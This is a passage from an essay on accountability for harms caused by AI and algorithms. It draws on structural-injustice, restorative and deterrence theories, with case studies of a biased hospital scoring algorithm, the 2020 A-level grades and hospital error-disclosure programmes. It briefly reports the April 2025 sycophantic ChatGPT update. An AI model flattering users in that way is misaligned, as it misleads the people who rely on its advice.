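- **Privilege** is the benefit a party gets from that process, whether or not it chose to benefit.
- **Interest** is a party's stake in changing things, and those who suffer the injustice usually have the greatest.
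- **Collective ability** is access to unions, professional bodies or other organisations through which people can act together.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies the model to the AI industry. Many people who label training data for AI systems work long hours on short contracts for very low pay, in conditions much like those of Young's garment workers. Buddeberg concludes that responsibility extends beyond the companies to states, users and the workers themselves.

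The liability model works reasonably well for some AI failures, such as the release of the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, which was an identifiable decision by a single company. Young's model is more useful when a system harms people while doing just what its designers asked.

### A scoring algorithm in American hospitals

American hospitals use software to pick out patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that one such algorithm was biased against Black patients. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, use Young's ideas to explain the bias. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients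 lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those receiving the extra help, when they should have made up more than 46 percent.

An obvious fix is to predict illness as well as cost. Obermeyer's team tried this with the algorithm's maker, and their measure of the bias fell by 84 per cent. That should impress anyone who judges accountability by the fix, since the change took little new technical work and could direct care to many sick people whom the original algorithm would have missed.

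The fix doesn't change the difference in spending that misled the algorithm. Himmelreich and Lim suggest several causes of that difference, including stereotypes that make medical staff less responsive to Black patients, longer distances to hospitals and clinics, and distrust that leads some people to seek less care. These causes can also weaken the fix, because a model that predicts recorded illness may still miss people whose illness no doctor recorded.

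Applying Young's parameters to the case gives a rough division of the remaining work.

| Who | What they would have to change | Why the work falls to them |
|---|---|---|
| The software company | How it decides what a model should predict, and what it checks before a sale | It controls the design and earns money from it |
| Hospitals and insurers | How they buy and test software, and where they provide care | They control budgets and may save money when needs go unmet |
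| Doctors and nurses | How they listen to Black patients and refer them for treatment | They make the daily decisions and have professional bodies to organise through |
| Public authorities | Funding for badly served areas, and rules on testing | They can bind everyone else |
| Patients' groups | The pressure they put on the others, and the goals they set for reform | Their members have the most at stake and know where care fails |

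None of the parties in the table can complete the fix alone, and each can point to changes that another party has to make. The software company might say, correctly, that it doesn't run clinics. But it alone chose cost as the thing to predict, and it can change how it makes such choices without anyone's permission.

### Correcting an error and correcting the rule behind it

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris offered a way to judge whether a company has changed in this sense. In "Double Loop Learning in Organizations" (1977), he gave the example of a thermostat that corrects an error by turning on the heating in a cold room, which he called single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would include asking whether the thermostat is at the right setting. He thought organisations were generally much better at single-loop learning, partly because employees learn not to question policies that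 matter to their superiors. At one company he described, at least five employees knew a product was a failure six years before management gave up on it. The company lost more than $100 million on the product.

Replacing cost with illness looks like double-loop learning because it changes the algorithm's goal, but for the company it may only correct a single error. Somebody accepted cost as a measure of need, and nobody compared the scores with how ill the patients were. If the company still makes such decisions the same way, its next product could go wrong for the same reason. For example, a model that predicts missed appointments might give low priority to patients who live far from a clinic.

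Outsiders cannot see what a company's employees have learned, but they can look for changes in how it works. Release tests are the easiest change to check. The company could publish a test that compares the health of Black and white patients with the same score, along with the result that would block a sale. The test would be stronger evidence of change if the company ran it on all its scoring models, because a test of only the model that caused the scandal might just be part of the patch.

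Incentives are harder to observe. An auditor would want to know whether managers still earn bonuses for launching on time regardless of test results, and whether raising problems harms people's careers. Sales contracts matter too, because a customer that rewards the company only for cutting the customer's spending encourages it to predict costs, even if the company markets the product as a health tool.

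The last thing to look for is a particular person with the authority to stop a launch, preferably someone who does not report to the head of sales. After the April update, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future releases, which formally changed a rule. Better evidence would be a launch that a company delayed or cancelled under such a rule, to its own disadvantage, with records that an outsider could inspect. That would show only that the rule worked once, so someone would need to check again after public attention had moved on.

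### Neglected duties

Suppose instead that the software company corrects its algorithm and promises all these reforms but carries out none of them. A few years later, another of its products fails in the same way. A theory that looks only forward has trouble explaining what is wrong with this, because under that theory the company's duty is again to do better in future.

Martha Nussbaum raised this problem in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, which Young left unfinished when she died in 2006. Guljar quotes Nussbaum as saying that someone who has a forward-looking responsibility and lets the time for it pass is "guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility".

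Barry and Ferracioli (2013) take the point further in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, arguing that if failing to act adds nothing to what people owe, those who could easily help now have less reason to do so. The results can also be unfair. They imagine a country that cannot improve its workers' conditions because it has wasted its money on the military, and ask whether more prudent countries should have to contribute more. A technology company could similarly spend its testing budget on marketing and then plead that it lacked the staff to test.

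Guljar treats Nussbaum's objection mainly as a worry about motivation, and replies that guilt and shame often make people defensive, while the hope of building a better world can move them to act. Organised public pressure can also move companies that feel no guilt. The claim about defensiveness fits what happened in factories that punished workers for their mistakes. But a neglected duty is a fault whether or not it helps to say so, and the reply does not answer this part of Nussbaum's objection. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, also doubts the practical claim, arguing that Young's model is much less realistic and socially effective than it is meant to be.

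Both sides appeal to the campaign against sweatshops. Guljar says it succeeded by organising pressure on powerful corporations, not by making every shopper feel guilty. Barry and Ferracioli say it succeeded at least partly because campaigners blamed companies such as Nike and made shoppers feel strongly that they were taking part in something unacceptable. Neither account offers evidence that separates the effects of blame from those of organisation. Organised pressure on a well-known company probably feels much like blame to the people who work there.

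Guljar has a stronger answer, the "transformative sanction". Authorities may impose such a measure by force, but they choose it for its effect on an unjust structure, regardless of what anyone deserves. In 2013 a federal court ruled on the New York police department's practice of stopping and searching people in the street, and ordered changes to training, supervision and monitoring without punishing individual officers. A court might similarly order a software company to submit all its scoring models to an independent auditor, which would give a forward-looking duty some force. But the New York court could order reform because it had first found that the police had violated people's constitutional rights, so its order depended on a finding about the past.

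Young could probably have accepted this, since she wanted to keep the liability model alongside her own. She could say that neglecting a responsibility is a fault, and that the liability model then applies. This would blur the distinction between the two models, a distinction others have already questioned. In *Two forms of responsibility*, for instance, Beck (2020) agrees that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility but rejects several of the assumptions behind Young's distinction.

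The concession makes the view better for judging fixes. A patch may be a fair first response from a company that had no reason to expect a problem. But if the same failure returns and the company has not changed its tests, a second patch suggests that it neglected something it had reason to do.

### Who counts as contributing

Barry and Ferracioli also complain that Young never says precisely what it means to contribute to an injustice. She doesn't require that a person's action make a difference by itself. Contributing might mean joining a process that would have gone ahead anyway, or supplying a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to cause the harm. Who counts as a contributor depends on the definition. A hospital that bought the scoring algorithm would count on any sensible definition, but it is less clear whether a patient would count if her old records were used to train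 it.

They suspect that the liability model could mostly suffice if Young had not defined it so narrowly. Her version excuses people if the harm would have happened without them, a test that legal theorists widely reject. If two people light separate fires, each large enough to burn down a house, and the fires join and destroy it, both people are liable. Blaming a factory owner also doesn't excuse the retailer who demanded lower prices and faster delivery. By the same reasoning, the company that designed the algorithm and the hospitals that used it without checking it could all be liable for some of the cost of putting things right.

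Guljar interprets the complaint as being that the model gives people too little guidance, and replies that political problems require practical judgement and can't be solved by a formula. The four parameters help people ask the right questions. A shopper worried about sweatshops might conclude that she has little power alone but considerable power through her union, and that she should follow the workers' lead. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants instructions, but it doesn't settle who has contributed.

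When Guljar does try to be precise, a new difficulty appears. The article turns the parameters into a checklist for transformative sanctions, under which a sanction is justified only if:

- its target has the power to change the structure;
- letting the target off would protect an unearned advantage;
- the affected communities want the measure;
- the measure would help people to act together more widely.

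Guljar treats communities that have organised and stated their demands as a sign that the third condition holds. Patients whom an algorithm passes over often don't know that it scored them, so they have no reason to organise against it. Applied strictly, the checklist would therefore give a company the most protection when the people it harmed were unaware of the harm.

The vagueness matters less for the makers of AI systems than for most others. A company that chose the system's target, ran the tests and earned the revenue has contributed on any definition, and it ranks high on both power and privilege. Responsibility is harder to judge for those less involved in making the product, such as a hospital that bought the software in good faith, or a nurse who trusted its scores because her manager told her to.

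## The view that accountability is owed first to the people already harmed

The corrected hospital algorithm could direct extra care to Black patients whom the original would have missed, but it did nothing for those already missed, some of whom had presumably become sicker. Restorative theorists ask what these patients need now and who has a duty to provide it before asking how the next version should work.

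### Needs, obligations and the right to refuse

Howard Zehr (2009), one of the founders of the restorative justice movement, summarizes its theory on a single page in *Restorative justice in threes*. On this view, harming people creates needs, the needs create obligations, and the obligation is to put things right. Criminal courts usually ask which rules someone broke, who did it and what that person deserves. Zehr asks instead who suffered, what they need and who ought to meet those needs. Engineers can write an excellent postmortem without addressing these questions. In its second post on sycophancy, OpenAI did not ask what someone who had acted on the chatbot's advice might need.

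In *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (2006) borrows Bovens's distinction between passive responsibility, which others hold a wrongdoer to, and active responsibility, which someone takes on to put things right. A maker that fixes its system promptly, without waiting for a court order, seems to take active responsibility. But Braithwaite considers justice unfinished until the people with a stake in the injustice accept the wrongdoer's account of what it will do about it.

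In a restorative conference, the offender, the victim, their families and others affected sit in a circle. The offender proposes a way to make amends, and anyone can reply that it isn't enough. If either the victim or the offender vetoes the outcome, the case goes to the ordinary courts. A company that chooses its own remedy and then declares the matter closed skips the step Braithwaite cares about most, in which the people affected can say whether the remedy is enough.

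Braithwaite and his colleagues developed the method for companies with Australian business regulators. When the managers behind an offence refused to accept responsibility, the regulator called another meeting and invited their boss. In one case the regulator had to go up to the chairman of the board, who was ashamed of what the company had done. He fired the chief executive, which Braithwaite concedes was "not very restorative", and agreed to compensate the victims generously and to take internal measures to prevent a repeat. This is only one anecdote, and the regulator could have gone to court if the chairman had refused, but the same meeting led to both redress for the victims and changes within the company.

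There is broader evidence from criminal justice, where Canadian government researchers combined 32 evaluations and found that offenders kept restorative agreements more often than comparison groups kept theirs or complied with court orders. In a later review, both victims and offenders were more likely to think that the offender had been "held accountable" after a restorative process than after a trial. Offenders who agree to face their victims may be more reliable to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. A company is also in a different position from a teenager who has to face the person he robbed, because it can send its lawyers instead.

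### Owing repair without deserving full blame

Much of the worry about responsibility gaps assumes that a party must deserve blame before it owes anyone anything. The philosopher Erin Kelly, in *Reparative Justice*, rejects this assumption. She doubts that we can tell whether a given wrongdoer could have done better, and she thinks this doubt undermines punishment that aims to give people what they deserve. But the burden of the harm will still fall on someone, whether that is the party that acted badly, the victim or people who had nothing to do with it. Kelly argues that it is often fairest to put the burden on the party that acted badly, even if that party is not fully to blame. Its obligations might include telling the truth, returning what the victim lost or reforming an institution.

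Kelly's argument also covers groups. People who coordinate their plans share responsibility for what the group does, even if each contributed little and none intended the result. She contrasts them with the last driver to cross the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis before it collapsed, who may have added the final strain but was not part of any common plan. The staff of an AI company do have a common plan, in which one person designs a reward signal, another reads the test results and a manager approves the release. On Kelly's view, they can owe repair together even if no one establishes which of them caused the failure, though she does not think this kind of complicity justifies punishing them.

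This makes it much harder for a company to argue that its system was too complicated for anyone to foresee the problem. It does not make companies responsible for everything, because Kelly's main argument still requires conduct faulty enough to justify shifting the loss to them. In her conclusion she goes somewhat further, writing that it is often appropriate for those who caused harm to take responsibility even if they are perhaps not blameworthy at all, because otherwise the loss stays with people who did nothing to cause it.

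### Harms and wrongs

Kelly's argument applies to harm that is also unjust, but writers on AI often treat harm and injustice as the same thing. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg to distinguish them. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, while a wrong is unjust treatment, meaning a morally indefensible act or omission.

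A person can be harmed without being wronged, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company has good reason to cut staff and uses a fair automated system to choose who goes. An employee who loses her job is harmed, but nobody has wronged her. Now suppose another company's software rejects a qualified applicant because of her race, and she takes a job elsewhere that she would have preferred anyway. The company has wronged her, even though she is no worse off.

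Fixes and compensation both address harms. If a company's hiring software discriminates against an applicant without causing her any loss, correcting the software benefits later applicants, but there is nothing to compensate her for. She still has a claim against the company, at least to an admission that it discriminated against her. Anyone who considered only losses would overlook that claim.

Diberardino and colleagues also apply the distinction to the hospital scoring algorithm, and argue that even the white patients who benefited from it were wronged, because the system treated them unjustly too. This seems a stretch, since it's hard to say what the company would owe those patients. Their point about context is more useful. A cook who cuts her finger has been harmed, but if the kitchen was dangerously run, her employer has probably wronged her as well. Similarly, someone who followed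 a chatbot's bad advice can't tell whether they were wronged or just unlucky until the maker explains what it knew, so a silent patch leaves them unable to find out.

### The exam grades of 2020

In 2020 the British authorities cancelled A-levels, the exams on which university places largely depend, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had used statistics to standardise grades before, but *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) describes this as the first time Ofqual completely predicted every student's grade. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the results based on how the school's earlier students had done.

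According to *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), it was reasonable to consider a school's record, because some schools predict grades more generously than others. But it was unfair to make individual grades follow that record so closely, because a grade is supposed to reflect what one person has achieved. A strong student at a school with poor past results could lose a university place because of how other students had performed in earlier years. That is a wrong in Feinberg's sense, arguably even for students whose grades were correct.

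Students protested, and on 17 August the authorities dropped the algorithm and went back to the teachers' grades. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) judged the process in England "in some ways pretty transparent", since Ofqual had consulted widely about its plans in April, although two critics writing in Prospect had found few documents as hard to understand as Ofqual's report.

The reversal went further than most fixes, such as rolling back a chatbot, because it changed decisions the system had already made. It should therefore be the kind of fix most likely to satisfy a restorative theorist. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* concludes that the algorithm had no impact on the grades students eventually received and caused only about a week of angst.

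Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, found something different in Bangladesh, where many students take A-levels from two British exam boards that Ofqual oversees. From July 2021, they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers for about an hour at a time, all but three of them twice. They also had 103 informal conversations, at first mainly to gain the trust of people who feared retribution for talking.

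The algorithm required teachers to rank their students without ties, so they had to separate students they thought equally good, and they told the researchers that this affected the grades they gave. When the boards dropped the algorithm, they promised that no one would get less than the teacher's grade, but they didn't ask the teachers to grade anyone again. The revised grades still reflected the ranking, which one teacher described as "the ghost of the algorithm". All the teachers said they would have graded differently without it.

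Local customs made matters worse. Students in Bangladesh often do most of their studying in the last month or two before an exam, so their earlier classwork was a poor guide to how they would have done. Teachers also mark practice exams harshly to make students work harder, and many had assumed that the algorithm would correct for this. Reverting to the teachers' grades would have kept any harshness they had expected it to remove. No participants recalled the boards asking for their views on the method, and the boards first described the statistical procedure around 31 July, six weeks after the deadline for submitting grades.

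The system also harmed people who had no grades at stake. When the results came out on 11 August, students could not reach the boards in Britain, so they turned on their teachers. One anonymous teacher with more than twenty years' experience had 83 missed calls in two hours and began to question their worth in the job. The boards had not paid teachers for the extra work. An engineer looking for errors in the grades would not have counted teachers among the victims, but asking who suffered, as Zehr does, quickly identifies them.

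After the reversal, every student in the study had the same grade as before or a better one. Most still spoke of a "bad aftertaste" and a deep sense of injustice. One complained that the boards had never explicitly acknowledged removing the algorithm. Ehsan and colleagues use the term "algorithmic imprint" for effects like these, which remain in records, relationships and people's minds after a system stops running.

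The evidence for the "ghost in the grades" is weaker than the phrase suggests. Teachers were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and in the second round of interviews the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint before asking for reflections on it. Nobody compared the final grades with grades that teachers had assigned without a ranking. The reports of anger and humiliation are more reliable, because participants were describing their own experience and had voiced some of it in the street at the time.

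### Walker's six tasks of moral repair

In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) use the Bangladeshi interviews to argue that the usual responses to algorithmic harm are not enough, even in combination. Shutting a system down prevents further damage but does not repair the damage already done, and it may lead people to think that the harm ended with the system. Reversing a decision aims to restore someone's earlier position, but the students still felt wronged after getting their grades back. Compensation can make up for losses that a reversal cannot undo, but Wong and Rieder think it treats the harm as a transaction, when the people harmed also need to regain their standing as equals whom it is wrong to treat this way.

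They take their alternative from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker. Her 2006 book *Moral repair* opens with Ariel Dorfman's play *Death and the Maiden*, in which a survivor of political torture captures the man she believes tortured her. The survivor imagines doing to him everything he did to her, but she demands a full confession in his own handwriting. She wants this partly because the official truth commission will investigate only cases that ended in death, and so will never hear her story. Walker writes that "no wrong is ever undone", but that what happens afterwards can still go well or badly. She doesn't oppose punishment, but she treats it as one response among many and asks whether each response repairs anything.

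The table lists Walker's six tasks as Wong and Rieder report them, with a judgement on how far a patch or a payment could perform each.

| Task | Does a patch perform it? | Does compensation? | What else Ofqual's case called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place responsibility on wrongdoers and those who share it | No | Only if the payer admits fault | An account of who tied grades so closely to schools' records, and who approved it |
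| Acknowledge and address the wrong and the harm | No, it protects later users | It addresses some of the harm | Apologies to students and teachers, and a hearing for their stories |
| Reinstate the moral standards that the wrong threw into doubt | Partly, if the maker says which standard the old system broke | Partly, if a court or regulator orders it in public | A commitment that grades will reflect a student's own work |
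| Create trust that others share those standards and respond to them | Partly, if outsiders can check that it works | A little | A say for teachers and students in any later system |
| Nourish hope that people who hold those standards deserve trust | A little | A little | Public bodies that take complaints seriously |
| Reconnect wrongdoers and victims where possible | No | No | Direct contact between the boards and the schools |

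The authorities did some of the things listed in the last column. In England, the education secretary and Ofqual's chair apologised publicly on the day of the reversal. But the prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", which shifted responsibility away from the officials who had commissioned and approved it.

A patch scores badly in the table, but moral repair usually can't succeed without one. Reviewing Walker's *Moral Repair*, Wilburn (2007) complains that she says too little about whether wrongdoers improve, since it is little comfort to hear someone acknowledge a mistake they are likely to make again. An apology from a company that leaves the faulty system running would be close to an insult. Wong and Rieder include assurances of non-recurrence in what wrongdoers owe. This gives some support to defenders of fixes, because it makes the fix part of what victims are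 owed and gives victims a reason to insist that it works.

Some of the six tasks may not suit a case like Ofqual's. Walker is mainly concerned with grave and often violent wrongs, and having the wrong grades for six days is a much milder harm. Wilburn describes her view that everyday apologies work because they draw on existing trust, which the worst wrongs have destroyed. Many AI failures are probably everyday wrongs, for which a frank admission and a small gesture would be enough. The students in Bangladesh may have needed more because they had so little trust in the boards to begin with. Several described the boards as colonial masters who cared only about their fees. Wong and Rieder offer no evidence that the further steps would have satisfied these students, and nobody seems to have tried those steps.

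### A hospital that began admitting its errors

Company lawyers tend to worry that admitting fault invites lawsuits, and engineers tend to worry that it discourages the candour they need to find the cause of a failure. Hospitals have the same worries, and some have tested whether an institution can make amends and still learn from its mistakes.

Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients when it made a medical error and offered them compensation. Such programmes generally also include an apology and an investigation of what went wrong. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the hospital's records from the six years before the change with those from the six years after.

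| Measure | Before full implementation | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by more than half. Kachalia and colleagues cautioned that comparing one hospital with its own past cannot show that the programme caused the change, and that malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospital also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could apologise and pay without persuading anyone else.

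Later research had better controls and less dramatic results. PSNet, a patient safety website run by an American health agency, summarises a comparison of four hospitals that adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that had not. The effects on claims and costs were all beneficial or neutral, which is enough to answer the fear that honesty would ruin hospitals financially.

KevinMD (2026), a medical website, describes a review published this year of programmes in which hospitals make amends to patients they have harmed. The review found lower legal costs and fewer claims, but only limited evidence of any effect on patients, families, staff or the quality and safety of care. The programmes are meant to help patients and prevent the next error, but researchers have mostly counted claims and money, which hospitals already record. A fall in claims may mean that patients felt the hospital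 had treated them properly, or that they settled before learning what their case was worth.

The Michigan programme is useful to AI companies mainly because it shows that an institution can investigate a failure, tell the victim what it found and offer money as part of one routine. The comparison is limited because a hospital knows who its patients are and usually has a doctor who can talk to them in person, whereas a chatbot company may learn of a harm only from a newspaper or a court filing.

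### Apologies as publicity

If apologising saves money, institutions may do it for that reason. UW Medicine promotes disclosure programmes partly for their "bottom-line value", and quotes a specialist who says that many hospital executives are seeking advice because of recent verdicts of more than $100 million. In *Harmful clinical outcomes, medical malpractice litigation and the Michigan Model* (2025), Richard Boothman recommended the approach to New Mexico's legislators and disclosed that his consulting firm works for hospitals interested in it. He also co-wrote the 2010 study.

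Apologies may come with smaller payments to injured patients. Many American states have passed laws that stop lawyers from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a finding by Ho and Liu that patients in these states received an average of $32,342, or 13 percent, less than patients elsewhere. The American Association for Physician Leadership presents it as a success that the median payment under two Massachusetts programmes was $75,000, compared with a national median of $225,000 after a malpractice lawsuit. Patients who sue often have more serious injuries and have to pay their lawyers, so the two medians are not directly comparable. But a patient might reasonably wonder whether the apology mostly benefits the people making it.

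An apology made out of self-interest can still have value, as a refund can. The patient still learns the truth, which may matter more to her than the hospital's reasons for telling it. It is better to judge an apology by what it commits the institution to. A victim can act on an apology that names the wrong decision, comes with an offer, and leaves her free to consult a lawyer and refuse. "We fell short", addressed to 500 million people, commits the institution to little. Braithwaite's rule that the victim can reject the account protects better against empty apologies than any test of sincerity, and it also works for corporations, whose sincerity is hard to test.

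### Unknown victims and harms spread thin

Restorative justice depends on bringing people together, which seems hopeless when the victims are unknown. No one has a list, for example, of the users who took bad advice from GPT-4o in April 2025.

Often, though, the victims are unknown because nobody has looked. Ofqual had every student's name. Hospitals could rerun old records through the corrected algorithm to find patients who should have qualified for help, and call them in. OpenAI could have written to account holders who used the faulty version, explaining the fault and giving them a way to report what had happened. That would reach more of those harmed than a blog post does, even if some people ignored the message and the seriously harmed might not recognise themselves in it. If a search is impossible because the maker kept no records, or kept them for only a few days, the maker should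 at least have to explain that choice.

Harm spread thinly over millions of people is a different problem. If a chatbot gives ten million users slightly worse advice for a week, it would be unreasonable to expect a meeting with each of them. It helps a little to separate harms from what Feinberg calls mere hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but do not set back anyone's interests. Much of what users disliked about the April update was probably of that kind, and a public explanation may be all that anyone owes those users.

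But an average can hide a few people who suffered badly among millions who hardly noticed, and a restorative process should try to find those few. People can also be seriously wronged with little or no loss, as the job applicant was. People who suffered the same wrong could choose representatives to question the maker, much as Cooper and colleagues propose for accountability forums. This would remove the personal encounter that gives restorative justice much of its force. It is also unclear who should speak for people who have never met and may disagree about what they want.

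### When there is no clear wrongdoer

Walker's list begins with placing responsibility on wrongdoers, which looks impossible if the responsibility gap is real. Wong and Rieder accept that this is a serious difficulty but reply that it can't be a reason to do nothing. They propose "communal responsibility". When nobody can establish which individuals are responsible, or when those individuals refuse to act, the community should acknowledge what happened to the victims, reaffirm the standards that failed them and make sure the injustice does not go unanswered. Walker warns that victims whose community ignores them suffer a "second injury" of abandonment. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar position on AI errors in criminal justice, arguing for a move from individual criminal liability to collective responsibility.

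The reply is persuasive about acknowledgement, since a parliament can hold hearings, or a regulator can publish victims' accounts, without first settling whose fault the failure was. It is less persuasive about who should pay. Kelly defended reparative justice on the grounds that those who contributed to a harm should pay for it before people who did nothing wrong, and most of a community falls into the second group. If taxpayers fund the repair whenever a system is too complicated for anyone to trace the fault, companies have a reason to keep their systems complicated and their records poor.

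Kelly's lower threshold usually makes this unnecessary. The maker of an AI system has nearly always coordinated the work and accepted the revenue, so it can owe money and an explanation even if no employee deserves blame. The community then has the narrower job of supporting the victims and putting pressure on the maker. This is close to Walker's view, since she expects communities to place responsibility on wrongdoers as well as comfort those they hurt.

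Something like communal repair took place in Bangladesh. After the boards revised the grades, many students apologised to their teachers, and the teacher with the 83 missed calls received flowers and said they meant the world. The teacher was still angry with the boards, which had used teachers "as human shields" and left students to do the apologising.

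## The view that a fix cannot replace blame, penalties and liability

A company can apologise, pay the people it hurt and repair its product, and still never face blame for the decision that caused the harm. Defenders of the fault-based position object to this for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is desert, the idea that people who act wrongly deserve blame or punishment, whether or not it does any good. The other is deterrence, the idea that companies take more care to avoid harm when they expect to pay for it. The two can conflict, because a huge fine on a company that did nothing wrong might deter others well even though the company wouldn't deserve it.

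### The retribution gap

Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to the wrong, and on that view a repair doesn't change what they deserve. If a man drives too fast with worn brakes and hits a child, he should replace the brakes, but no court would treat the repair as his sentence.

When an AI system causes harm, there may be nobody to punish. The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous warplane that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Neither the programmer nor the commanding officer chose the target, and Sparrow thought nobody could punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024), the legal philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who see an agent cause harm want to hold somebody morally responsible and punish them. When a machine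 causes harm that no human could control, he argued, people still want to blame and punish somebody, but nobody deserves it. Danaher called this a retribution gap.

He warned that it could lead people to blame a programmer who had taken every sensible precaution, or to lose faith in courts that never hold anyone responsible. Makers might also "toy with the quirks and biases of human blame-attribution" so that the public blames the machine. If people think the model is the culprit, retraining it or switching it off looks like justice, and the company can carry out that punishment itself.

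Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*), but the customer won.

### Whom people blame for a machine's crime

Kneer and Christen tested part of Danaher's claim with an online experiment. They recruited 398 people and excluded non-native speakers and anyone who rushed or failed an attention check. This left 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

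All participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human. The rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

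Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or an AI flew the plane. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of these differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

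| Moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more the human pilot bore than the AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more the general bore when he sent the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| AI pilot's rating compared with the middle of the scale | Above | No clear difference | Above |
| General's rating when he sent a human | No clear difference | Above | No clear difference |

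The average blame rating for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions of the story, and above the middle of the scale in every country. So people did not blame the two of them less overall when a machine was involved, but they shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general. They also put a surprising amount of blame on the machine.

The differences between countries are less certain than they look in the table. Germans seemed to distinguish most sharply between human and AI pilots, but the test for whether the effect varied by country fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. All three countries are also rich democracies. A bigger limitation is that Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility but not punishment, so they did not measure the desire for retribution that the retribution gap is named after. Describing a machine as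 making its own decisions also strongly encourages people to blame it, whereas somebody who got bad advice from a chatbot might think of the company first.

In Kneer and Christen's study, a general received more blame for sending a machine on a bombing mission than for sending a human pilot, but less than the pilot received for carrying out the bombing. They connect this with research by Feier and colleagues, which found that superiors avoid more punishment when they delegate a task to a machine rather than a person. If that holds outside the laboratory, AI companies have something to gain from describing a failure as the model's behaviour.

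### Danaher's case for some gaps

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher himself later argued that a gap in responsibility can be a good thing. He starts from choices in which every option breaks a moral obligation. For example, a doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail somebody whatever she does. Danaher says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, while handing it to a machine might spare everyone, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for what the machine decides.

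He says only that this is sometimes true and that some automated systems make tragic choices harder. The claim applies well to rationing ventilators in a pandemic, but less well to a company that skips a test to save money, because saving money is not a moral duty on a par with protecting users.

Some decisions about fixes do come closer to being tragic. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing the company, called this a "good first step", but told Fortune (2025) that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young users who had grown emotionally dependent on the chatbots. Letting them continue was dangerous, and cutting them off may have been too. Even if nobody deserves blame for how the company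 handled that choice, somebody might deserve blame for designing a product that led to it. Jain said the new policy did not change the design features that encourage dependence, in adults as well as children.

The retribution gap therefore weakens the argument from desert less than it first appears to, because it concerns harms that nobody could have controlled. Most complaints about AI companies concern decisions that people made, often after someone had warned them. A better objection is that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, staff and customers, most of whom had no part in the decision. A retributivist ought to prefer penalties for particular managers.

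### What a careless firm expects to pay

The argument from deterrence doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. In an invented example, a firm can test an AI system before release for $5 million. The test would remove a 25 percent risk of a failure that costs other people $40 million. If the firm skips the test and the system fails, a fix costs $1 million.

The expected loss to other people is a quarter of $40 million, or $10 million, so the test is well worth its price to society. Whether it is worth the price to the firm depends on who would have to pay for that loss.

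| What the firm pays for after a failure | Expected cost without the test | Cost with the test | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix only | $0.25 million | $5 million | Skips the test |
| The fix and all $40 million of losses | $10.25 million | $5 million | Tests |
| The fix and a quarter of the losses, because most victims never sue | $2.75 million | $5 million | Skips the test |
| The fix and $15 million of losses, because the firm has no more money | $4 million | $5 million | Skips the test |

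If a firm only has to fix its product after a failure, it has a good financial reason to release the product untested, even if it is prompt, honest and highly skilled at fixing it. Faster and cheaper fixes strengthen this incentive because each failure then costs the firm less. Defenders of fixes tend to treat the ease of correcting software as an advantage, and it does benefit the next user.

The last two rows show how easily liability can fall short. In this example, the firm tests only if it expects to pay more than $19 million of the $40 million. Courts can make up for victims who never sue by awarding more to those who do. If only a quarter of the losses reach a court, damages must be four times the harm to restore the original incentive.

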